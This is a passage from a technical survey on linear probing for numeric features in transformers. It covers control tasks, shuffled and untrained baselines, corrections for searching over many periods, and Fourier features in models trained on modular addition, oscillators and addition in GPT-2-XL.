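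More restricted shuffles can test more specific explanations for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

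For log n, the analogous control shuffles the values only among numbers with the same digit count. The control probe can still use digit count, so the gap between its score and the real probe's score measures what the real probe recovers beyond digit count.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, meaning how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. They object to choosing probes for selectivity because a lookup table solves a control task optimally, so selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

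This objection has little force when the target is a function of a number. If an activation identifies n, it also determines log n, sin n and any random value that a control task assigns to n. Mutual information is at its maximum for all of these, so it can't distinguish between them. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove a similar result, that the language model BERT contains exactly as much information about a word's label as the original sentence does, as long as no two activations coincide. They conclude that the field should study how easily a probe can extract information, but leave open how to define ease. One definition is how well a linear probe predicts the function on unseen numbers. This is narrow, but it fits the hypothesis being tested, that the function is present in linear form.

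*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem with ranking probes by selectivity, the gap between their accuracy on real and random tags. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would therefore rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Each random tag depends on the word, which the activations encode, so the activations can also contribute to control accuracy.

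The same problem affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Similarly, a layer that encodes each number's identity more clearly could be less selective for log n even if it encodes log n just as well. Splitting the data by value avoids this problem.

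Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the random baseline but replace accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine a sender who has all the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, the total length in bits is

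L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block)

where p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. On ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the code for the random tags was longer, 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe settings on that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length was right in all ten.

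A learning curve, which plots a number probe's R² on unseen numbers against the count of distinct training numbers, can help distinguish a circular feature from a digit code or random values. If the activations held only a noiseless circle of period 10, three numbers with different last digits would be enough to fit the probe. If they instead encode each last digit separately, the probe needs at least one example of every digit. Random values stay unpredictable for unseen numbers, however many numbers the probe trains on.

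### Shuffled, random and untrained baselines

Kadlčík and colleagues ran two controls on their probes. In one, they replaced the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors. In the other, they shuffled the embeddings so that each number received another number's vector. Accuracy was 0 in both. A high score in either would have meant the probing procedure itself was producing the result. Shuffling is the stricter test because it keeps the actual vectors, including any outliers and clusters.

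Both controls destroy the link between a vector and the way its number is written, so neither can show that the score depends on training the model. An untrained model keeps that link. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3%, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov likewise kept the embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. Accuracy in the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% for parts of speech, but from 86.4% to 77.6% for labelling phrases.

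When the inputs are numbers, a probe's score on an untrained model depends heavily on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits 7,412 into four digits, the residual stream at the last token includes the embedding for "2". There are only ten digit embeddings, even when the weights are random, so a probe can learn the right value of cos(2πn/10) for each one. It could then score almost perfectly on a split by value, where the test numbers are left out of training. If every number has its own token, as the integers from 0 to 999 do in the models Kadlčík and colleagues tested, an untrained model has an unrelated random vector for each number, and the probe should score no better than chance on that split.

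Researchers can also fit the probe directly to the model's inputs to see how much of the score the layers could have added. For a number written in digits, the input can be a list of zeros and ones that marks which digit is in each place. Both n and cos(2πn/10) are exact weighted sums of these entries, since n is the sum of its digits multiplied by their place values, and the cosine depends only on the last digit. A cosine of period 7 can't be written as such a sum, because it depends on all the digits jointly. In a model that splits numbers into digits, decoding a period of 7 would therefore be better evidence of computation than decoding a period of 10.

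Pimentel and colleagues build their method around this kind of comparison. They compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT provided more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It provided more about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

### Digit count, frequency and spelling

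A probe for log n may succeed because it reads something that accompanies log n. Partial R² measures what the activations explain after a known covariate has done its part:

partial R² = (R²_both − R²_cov) / (1 − R²_cov)

Here R²_cov comes from a regression on the covariate alone, and R²_both from one that also includes the activations. If digit count alone explains 0.89 of the variance in log n, and digit count and the activations together explain 0.95, partial R² is 0.06/0.11, or 0.55. Both R² values should come from held-out numbers. Cacioli applied partial R² to distances between activations and found 55–63% for log n and 8–15% for digit count.

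Frequency is harder to remove. Cacioli found that the frequency of an integer n in a large web corpus is roughly proportional to n^−0.77. If this held exactly, the logarithm of frequency would be a linear function of log n, and no regression could separate the two. Regression can separate them only because of exceptions such as round numbers and recent years. Cacioli instead tested 26 nouns about as frequent as his numbers, and their arrangement followed meaning rather than frequency.

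String similarity is a property of pairs, usually measured by edit distance, the number of characters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one string into the other. An analysis of distances can include it as another predictor. A probe handles one number at a time, so the corresponding covariates are the number's digits. This control is useless for cos(2πn/10) because the last digit determines the target, so R²_cov is 1 and no variance is left for the activations to explain.

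Writing "forty-seven" instead of "47" breaks part of the link, although "seven" still reveals the last digit. Cacioli planned a test with number words but did not run it.

### Searching over periods

Suppose that a researcher tries 50 periods and accepts any result that is significant at the 5% level. If no feature exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

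With 150 periods, the number in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the chance of at least one false positive would exceed 99.9%. Trying every layer as well multiplies the number of tests by the number of layers.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.001 for 50 periods. It is safe but can be too strict when tests overlap. Tests overlap here because waves of period 98 and 99 are almost the same target on the numbers from 0 to 99, and neighbouring layers have similar activations.

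Repeating the whole search on shuffled data takes the overlap into account:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best held-out R² over all periods and layers.
2. Shuffle the numbers once, using the same new order for every period and layer.
3. Repeat the entire search, including the choice of ridge penalty, and record the best score again.
4. Do this 999 times and count how many of the shuffled maxima reach the real one.

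If no shuffled run matches the real one, the p-value is 0.001. The comparison is fair because each shuffled run has as many chances to succeed as the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* differs slightly in that it reuses the penalty chosen for the real probe on each control probe, which could put the control at a small disadvantage.

For a given layer, split and penalty, a ridge probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the training targets. Shuffling changes only the targets, so the researcher computes the matrix once and reuses it for every shuffle instead of refitting the probe.

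If a probe learns its own frequencies, training includes the search over frequencies, so the probe has to be retrained for every shuffle. Another option is to choose the period using half of the numbers and test only that period on the other half.

### Waves that come from smoothness

Shuffling destroys every kind of order in the activations, so a result that beats the shuffled baseline may reflect only a tendency of nearby numbers to have similar activations. Such smoothness can produce waves without any periodic mechanism.

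Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in principal component analysis. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* demonstrates that smooth or shifted signals yield oscillating components even if nothing in the source oscillates, a result Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a minimal example in which many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped curve, each at a slightly different time. Adding a multiple of the curve's slope to the curve approximates a small shift, so the analysis returns the curve and then further components that resemble its derivatives. Together they look like waves of increasing frequency.

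The general reason is short enough to write out. Let c(r) be the covariance between the activations of two numbers that are r apart, and suppose that it depends only on r and that the range wraps around. Applying this covariance to a wave that fits the range a whole number of times gives

Σ c(r) cos(ω(n − r)) = λ cos(ωn), with λ = Σ c(r) cos(ωr)

The sine terms cancel because c(r) = c(−r), so the wave is only scaled by λ, which makes it a principal component. The data affect only λ, the variance along each wave, and for smooth data most of the variance is in the longest waves. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link to the Fourier transform for physical systems that look the same from every lattice site.

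Numbers from 0 to 99 don't wrap around, so the principal components of smooth data match sine and cosine waves only approximately. The first two tend to resemble half a cycle and a full cycle of a cosine. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which can look like part of a circle or a helix. Long periods are the most likely to produce false positives this way. A wave of period 100 completes one cycle over this range and could come from smoothness alone, whereas a wave of period 10 completes ten and would explain little of the variance in smooth data.

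A good control keeps the data's smoothness but removes the supposed feature. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* re-examines recordings in which neural activity appeared to rotate. Shuffling the experimental conditions separately for each neuron did not remove the rotation, so it did not depend on coordination between neurons in each condition.

For a number probe, the researcher can generate artificial activations whose similarity declines with the distance between numbers at about the same rate as in the real activations, then run the full procedure on them. The artificial data should match only the overall decline, because matching every detail of the covariance would copy any real period into the control. A simpler check is to compare nearby periods. A score that comes from smoothness should fall steadily as the period gets shorter, so smoothness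 alone doesn't explain a period of 10 scoring clearly higher than both 9 and 11.

### Checklist

- Report the count of distinct numbers next to the number of dimensions.
- Keep all prompts with the same number on one side of the split.
- Choose the layer, penalty and period without using the test numbers.
- Test on scattered numbers and on an unseen range. For a period of 10, also hold out one last digit.
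- Run the same procedure on shuffled numbers, an untrained model and the model's inputs.
- For log n, report partial R² after digit count and frequency.
- Repeat any search in full on shuffled data.
- For long periods, add a control with smooth artificial activations.

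## Probes in small transformers trained on known functions

In a pretrained language model, researchers have to guess which functions of a number are worth probing for. Training a small transformer on a formula they choose removes much of this guesswork, because they can work out from the formula which functions would help the model and at which tokens. Several algorithms can often produce the same correct answers, though, so researchers still have to use probes to tell them apart.

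### A sine that only later tokens need

Wu and colleagues wanted to find out whether a transformer computes a value at one position purely because later positions will need it. Their input is a sequence of 64 pairs (xₙ, zₙ). The number xₙ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and zₙ is a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the correct output is simply xₙ. When it is on, the correct output is

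yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The output at position n never depends on sin(10xₙ). Only the outputs at the next ten positions can depend on it, and only if their switches are on. At p = 0.01, all ten switches are off about 90% of the time.

The transformer had two layers and 128-dimensional activations. It could solve the task in two ways. It could compute sin(10xₙ) at each position n in the first layer and add the ten results in the second. Or it could gather the ten raw inputs in the second layer and apply all ten sines there, which would require a single MLP to approximate a complicated function of ten variables.

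At the input, the activation at position n correlates with xₙ but not with sin(10xₙ). After the first layer, a linear probe recovers sin(10xₙ), but not the sine of any earlier input. Since x and sin(10x) are nearly uncorrelated on these inputs, the first layer must have computed the sine.

After the second layer, the activation also correlates with the sines of the ten earlier inputs, all along the same direction, as expected if the model stores their sum. The ten terms are independent and have equal variance, so if the activation holds only the sum, a probe for any one of them can reach an R² of at most 0.1. A low R² for each sine therefore does not show that the model failed to encode them.

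Wu and colleagues computed R² on the same data they used to fit the probes. This is usually a mistake, but it does no harm here because a probe with 128 weights, fitted to pure noise on 50,000 samples, would have an average R² below 0.003, and the inputs are real numbers that practically never repeat.

Wu and colleagues trained a second set of models to test whether the early sine arises because it is useful at later positions. In ordinary training, an error at position 20 also adjusts the computation at position 15, because position 20 reads activations from there. The researchers removed this part of the gradient, so each position learned only from its own error. They call these models myopic. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but training does not adjust those activations to reduce errors at later positions.

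| Loss after | p = 1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |

These losses are divided by p to make the columns comparable. A model that always outputs 0 scores 1.26, and the myopic models barely improve on that. The ordinary models do well even at p = 0.01, where most of the sines they compute turn out to be useless.

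The comparison shows that good performance on this task depends on training signals from later positions. It is less direct evidence that the second layer reads the particular direction the probe found. A more direct test would subtract that direction at position n and measure the outputs at positions n + 1 to n + 10. The output at position n should not change, so editing and measuring at the same position would miss the feature's role.

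### The harmonic oscillator

In the oscillator study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the model receives the position x and velocity v of a mass on a spring at regular intervals of Δt and has to predict the next pair. The task is stated without sine or cosine. The spring's natural frequency ω₀ and the interval Δt differ between sequences, and neither is part of the input.

Without friction, the velocity is the rate of change of x, and the rate of change of v is −ω₀²x. Let A be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², 0), which turns the pair (x, v) into its rate of change. To advance the pair by one interval, one multiplies it by the matrix exponential

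e^(AΔt) = I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2! + (AΔt)³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix. Since A² = −ω₀²I, the even powers add up to a cosine and the odd powers to a sine:

e^(AΔt) = cos(ω₀Δt)·I + (sin(ω₀Δt)/ω₀)·A

For the position and velocity this means

xₙ₊₁ = cos(ω₀Δt)·xₙ + (sin(ω₀Δt)/ω₀)·vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = −ω₀ sin(ω₀Δt)·xₙ + cos(ω₀Δt)·vₙ

A probe for the entries of this matrix is therefore a probe for the cosine and scaled sines of an angle that the model has to infer. The angles in the training data are spread evenly over a full cycle.

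Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two approximations whose matrices contain no sines or cosines. A linear multistep method estimates the next pair from the rates of change at several earlier steps and needs the matrix AΔt. A Taylor expansion keeps only the first few terms of the series above, and the researchers used (AΔt)³ as its signature.

They judged each method by four criteria, which they had developed on the simpler task of inferring the slope w in y = wx:

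1. A probe can recover the method's matrix from the activations.
2. Models that encode the matrix better also make better predictions.
3. The matrix explains almost all the variance of some activation, as measured by a reverse probe.
4. Changing the matrix in the activations changes the output in the way the method predicts.

They applied the criteria to 25 transformers of the same sizes as those for the slope task.

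| Measure | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Best reverse-probe R² | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models better than guessing after intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the interventions in the last row, the researchers replaced an activation with the one that the reverse probe predicted from the method's matrix alone. If the model can still predict the motion, the matrix contains the information that later layers need. This was a low bar, because the model only had to beat "guessing", which meant always predicting the average of the dataset. Eleven models did so with each of the approximations, even though the researchers doubt that the models use them. These results show that an intervention can succeed with a matrix that merely correlates with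 the right one, although Kantamneni and colleagues state the fourth criterion as "if and only if". The size of the errors is better evidence, and the matrix exponential's errors were smaller by an order of magnitude. It also did best when the researchers altered Δt inside two of the models and checked whether the predictions changed to match.

The control with activations generated from the matrix exponential alone suggests that the competing approximations' fairly high probe and reverse-probe scores are by-products of the matrix exponential. Some overlap is unavoidable because the approximations' matrices are terms in the exponential's series. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the control can't rule out that a model combines several methods.

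The evidence is much weaker when friction slows the mass. The matrix exponential's best probe R² drops to 0.54, barely above the multistep method's 0.51, and its best reverse-probe score is only 0.16. Together, the three methods explain less than a quarter of the variance in any activation. The researchers suggest that the model may use a method they did not consider, or that an imprecise method may be good enough because the motion dies away.

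The experiment's design also makes the methods harder to tell apart in this case. The researchers limited Δt to a thirteenth of a cycle to keep the motion from dying out too early. Over this arc, the sine of an angle differs from the angle by less than 4%, so a probe can hardly distinguish a method that needs the sine from one that needs only the angle.

### The closed-form solution

A physicist would calculate the position at step k directly from the starting values:

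xₖ = x₀ cos(kω₀Δt) + (v₀/ω₀) sin(kω₀Δt)

Kantamneni and colleagues considered this closed-form solution unlikely for a transformer and did not probe for it. It contains the same functions as the matrix exponential and is identical to it at k = 1. Later in the sequence the two differ, because the matrix exponential uses cos(ω₀Δt) at every position, while the closed form uses cos(kω₀Δt), which changes from step to step.

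Probes could therefore distinguish the two methods by targeting both cosines at a late position such as k = 20. A linear probe couldn't recover the second cosine, cos(kω₀Δt), from the input xₖ alone. The two are uncorrelated because x₀ and v₀ are equally likely to be positive or negative.

The published results lean towards the matrix exponential. Many models kept working with activations rebuilt from e^(AΔt), which is the same at every step. Transformers trained only on lightly damped motion also predicted heavily damped motion, which does not oscillate and follows a different closed-form solution.

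There is another exact rule that the study doesn't consider:

xₖ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω₀Δt)·xₖ − xₖ₋₁

This rule needs the cosine but not the sine, and it also works for the velocity. A model that used it would score well on two of the matrix's four entries. The study summarises each matrix with a single score, so separate scores for the cosine and sine entries would be more informative.

### When the function is unknown

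On the slope task, Kantamneni and colleagues faced the opposite difficulty. They knew the quantity, w, but not which function of it the models encoded. A model could compute wx as exp(log w + log x), for example, and hold log w instead of w. Their solution, the Taylor probe, looks for a polynomial in w that a linear probe can read:

a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₘwᵐ ≈ a weighted sum of the activation's entries

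Canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the coefficients on the left and the weights on the right together to maximize the correlation between the two sides. The probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so it is still linear in them.

Three of the 25 models showed signs of encoding w², and allowing powers above 2 brought no real improvement. A Taylor probe can adapt its target to the data, so a high correlation shows only that some function of w is decodable, and held-out values matter even more than usual. The fitted coefficients indicate which function it is.

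Polynomials are a poor choice for fast waves. On the numbers from 0 to 99, cos(2πn/10) changes direction 19 times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least 20. Sines and cosines of several candidate periods would suit such a target better than powers. The researchers did not use the Taylor probe on the oscillator, where all their probes were for fixed matrix entries.

### Modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Unlike the researchers in the other studies here, they traced the calculation through the model's weights as well as its activations.

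The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for several frequencies w = 2πk/113. With k = 14, for example, the wave has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07. Attention and the MLP then combine the two numbers according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These are the nonlinear steps, because they multiply a function of a by a function of b. The last step is linear again. For each possible answer c, the model computes

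cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. A single frequency leaves little margin. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves exposes it. The model used five key frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines of a + b without fitting a probe. The matrix that converts the MLP's 512 neurons into outputs had only ten important directions, two for each key frequency. When they projected the neurons onto these directions, a single sine or cosine of w(a + b) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each projection. The directions work like linear probes whose weights come from the model itself, so they can't memorise anything, and the model's output depends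 on exactly these projections.

An ordinary probe on the embeddings would say much less, because there are fewer numbers (113) than entries in each embedding (128).

Most individual neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

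The researchers then removed each of the 56 possible frequencies from the outputs in turn. Only the five key frequencies mattered, and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. In the MLP activations, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for a uniform guess among 113 answers.

The embeddings also contained a sixth strong frequency that later parts of the model hardly used. A probe on the embeddings would detect six Fourier features, but its scores would not show which one was hardly used.

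The frequencies a model used depended on its random starting weights. Four more models with the same design each used three or four key frequencies, in different combinations. One used only k = 40, 44 and 53, so a search limited to the original five frequencies would have found nothing important in it.

Kantamneni and colleagues' second criterion, that better encoding should go with better performance, is harder to apply during training. Nanda and colleagues' model first memorised its training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the Fourier mechanism formed while the loss on unseen sums stayed high. Performance on those sums improved suddenly only afterwards, as the model lost what it had memorised. A lack of correlation between encoding and performance during that middle phase would have been misleading.

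### Other algorithms on the same circle

The same circular embeddings can support a different calculation. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas found competing hypotheses for the algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). An identity shows how an alternative is possible:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sum-to-product identities for sine and cosine imply that adding two points on the circle gives a point whose angle depends on a + b, without multiplying their coordinates. However, the new point's distance from the centre depends on a − b, and is almost zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. Probes for cos(wa) and sin(wa) would score equally well whether the model adds or multiplies coordinates. Checking whether the model's confidence in the correct answer varies with a − b would better distinguish the two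 algorithms.

Periodic structure also appears in sums with more terms. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), a one-layer transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31 has attention weights shaped like cosine waves.

### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), models trained on modular multiplication spread their embeddings about equally over all frequencies, instead of concentrating them on a few. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this even spread is an artefact of looking for periodic patterns in the wrong variable.

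The right variable is the discrete logarithm. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 cover all 112 nonzero remainders, so every nonzero a equals 3ᵐ for exactly one m from 0 to 111. This m is the discrete logarithm of a to base 3. For example, 3⁴ = 81, and 3⁵ = 243 leaves a remainder of 17, so the discrete logarithms of 81 and 17 are 4 and 5. The product of 81 and 17 leaves a remainder of 21, whose discrete logarithm is 4 + 5 = 9.

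Multiplication thus becomes addition modulo 112, which a model can solve with circles like those for ordinary modular addition. The probe targets for each circle are cos(2πkm/112) and sin(2πkm/112). Measured this way, the embeddings of the one-layer transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock* were concentrated on a few frequencies, and its neurons grouped cleanly by frequency.

Probes for all the ordinary periods can miss a perfectly linear feature. Suppose the activations hold one of these pairs exactly and nothing else. Linear probes for the usual targets, cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), would then average an R² of about 0.02, with the total spread evenly over all 56 frequencies.

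The discrete logarithm does not increase steadily with a number's size. For example, 81 can have a smaller discrete logarithm than 17. Finding that a model encodes discrete logarithms is therefore not evidence that transformers represent magnitudes on a logarithmic scale.

### From small models to large ones

The clean results above depend on conditions that language models don't meet. Nanda and colleagues' model performed one task with a single mechanism, and they warn that larger models combine many mechanisms and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. The oscillator models had one attention head, no normalisation and data without noise. High R² values and neurons devoted to one frequency are therefore poor benchmarks for a language model. But probes can fail in a model of any size for the same reasons they failed here: an unused frequency, a correlated by-product or a target in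 the wrong variable.

Wu and colleagues tested how far their finding extends by training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on ordinary text. Myopic training raised its loss only from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so computation done only for later positions accounted for little of what GPT-2 gained from context. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size in the Pythia family of language models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

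A language model may therefore compute a function of a number only at the token where it uses the result. A probe at the number could miss this, so it makes sense to probe both places.

### Detecting a sine in an equation

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a larger model, trained on 100 million equations. It performs symbolic regression, which means that it receives points computed from an unknown equation and writes out the equation symbol by symbol. The word "sin" never appears among the data points, so the model has to infer from the numbers that a sine is involved.

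The probes in this study predict whether the equation contains a given operator. Van Breda and Acar tested eight operators: addition, multiplication, power, exponential, logarithm, sine, cosine and tangent. Each probe reads the output of one component of the model, such as an attention head, averaged over the 50 vectors in which the model summarises the data. The probe has a hidden layer of ten nonlinear units, so it isn't strictly linear, although they describe the results in terms of linear decodability.

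To compare what probes could decode with what the model used, the researchers first searched for a circuit for each operator, meaning a set of components that is enough for the model to produce the operator when averages replace the outputs of all other components. One circuit for the sine had 57 components. With only these active, "sin" was among the model's top three choices for every test equation. When averages replaced the outputs of these components instead, "sin" was never among the top three.

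Probe accuracy differed little between components inside this circuit and those outside it. For the sine, it averaged 94% inside and 93% outside. Across all operators and search methods, the difference was significant at the 5% level in only 2 of 28 comparisons, both for the logarithm, where accuracy was 96% inside and 88% outside. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.4 significant results in 28 tests, so the logarithm result is tentative.

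These probes detect the symbol for a sine rather than its value. A test for values would keep the equation fixed and predict the sine at each point from the activation for that point. If the equation is y = x₁ + sin(x₂), the sine equals y − x₁, which is a linear function of the model's input, so a probe could succeed even if the model computed nothing. Using y = x₁·sin(x₂) instead, with x₁ positive as often as negative, removes this shortcut.

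## Sine and cosine features of numbers in pretrained language models

A probe for a sine needs a period, and in a pretrained language model nobody chose the periods. A Fourier transform can suggest candidates because it measures the strength of many periods at once. It takes a list of values f(0), f(1), …, f(N − 1), one for each number, and compares the list with a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles over it:

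Aₖ = Σ f(n) cos(2πkn/N)

Bₖ = Σ f(n) sin(2πkn/N)

The strength of the wave with period N/k is √(Aₖ² + Bₖ²).

### Fourier transforms across number tokens

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* examines GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it to add two numbers. Each number was at most 260 because the tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520, the largest possible sum. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

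The researchers applied the transform to the embeddings and the layer outputs. For the embeddings, they listed the values of each vector entry for the numbers from 0 to 520, transformed every list, and combined the strengths at each frequency. Periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and other pretrained models had similar peaks.

An attention or MLP layer outputs a single vector, h. The researchers first converted h into a list with one value per number by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token. This technique is called the logit lens. If uₙ is the row of the matrix for the number n, then n gets the score uₙ·h. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and its strongest component had a period of 2. The attention output of layer 40 was strongest at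 periods of 5 and 10.

This use of the transform is closely related to linear probing. Inserting the scores into the formula for Aₖ gives

Aₖ = Σ (uₙ·h) cos(2πkn/N) = cₖ·h, with cₖ = Σ cos(2πkn/N) uₙ

So Aₖ and Bₖ are weighted sums of the layer's output, with weights taken from the model rather than fitted. If the scores form a wave that peaks at the correct sum s, Aₖ and Bₖ are proportional to cos(2πks/N) and sin(2πks/N), so the layer's output encodes a cosine and sine of s.

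The researchers found the same periods when they averaged the strengths over the whole test set, but these averages are weaker evidence because they leave out where each wave peaks. A layer would produce the same peak at period 2 if it favoured even numbers regardless of the sum. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output scores. Since the number embeddings have these peaks, even a random vector would tend to produce scores with peaks at the same periods.

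### Approximate size and exact last digit

The researchers set the boundary between low and high frequencies at k = 50, a period of about 10. Long waves can only indicate the approximate size of the answer. A wave of period 520 is still at 0.99993 of its peak one number away from the correct answer, so a tiny phase error moves the peak to the wrong number. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 10 falls to 0.81 of its peak at the neighbours of 108, but it peaks again at 98 and 118. If the short waves determine the last digit, the long ones only need to be accurate to within 5. The five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to rank 108 first for this sum.

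To test this division of labour, the researchers filtered the layers' outputs by replacing each one with the nearest vector whose scores had no component at the frequencies they wanted to remove. The table gives the model's accuracy with filtering, compared with 99.74% without it.

| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
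| High | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, usually with the correct last digit. Without high frequencies in attention, they were off by less than 6. The researchers conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its remainder after division by small numbers such as 2, 5 and 10.

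This division is only approximate. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but removing them after attention has lost its own high frequencies lowers it by another 51. The MLPs evidently also carry information about the last digit, which becomes important when attention no longer provides it.

### What pretraining contributes

The researchers also trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, showed none of the peaks, and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% from random weights. With pretrained token embeddings held fixed and everything else trained from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained embeddings therefore contain something useful for addition. But the swap replaces the whole embedding, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from the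 sine and cosine features.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, isolated the effect of sine and cosine features by building them into number embeddings. Their method gives each number a single token and encodes each of its digits with two embedding dimensions, a sine and a cosine. On six-digit decimal addition, a model with these embeddings needed 64 times less data to reach 99% accuracy than models with ordinary number tokens. A model with 38 million parameters also outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Sines and cosines are therefore an effective input format for arithmetic, but a pretrained model could use a different one.

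Zhou and colleagues also state that ordinary number embeddings mainly reflect how often each number occurs in text. These embeddings can still have strong Fourier peaks, since a wave that a linear probe can read may account for only a small part of an embedding.

The peaks can appear without fine-tuning. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports peaks at similar periods in the layers of GPT-J and Phi-2, which received only four worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, Phi-2's in 73%, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations are not public, in 100%. If errors were spread evenly, only about 10% would be multiples of 10. These errors fit a mechanism with a wave of period 10, but they also fit any method that handles each digit separately.

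### Reading a number digit by digit

Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, and often not the last one. They interpreted this as a sign that models represent numbers as digits. They also asked Llama which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. A model that compared sizes should make far fewer errors on 121 and 821 than on 121 and 122. Llama's error rate was 6% when the units digit differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, so a larger gap did not consistently reduce errors.

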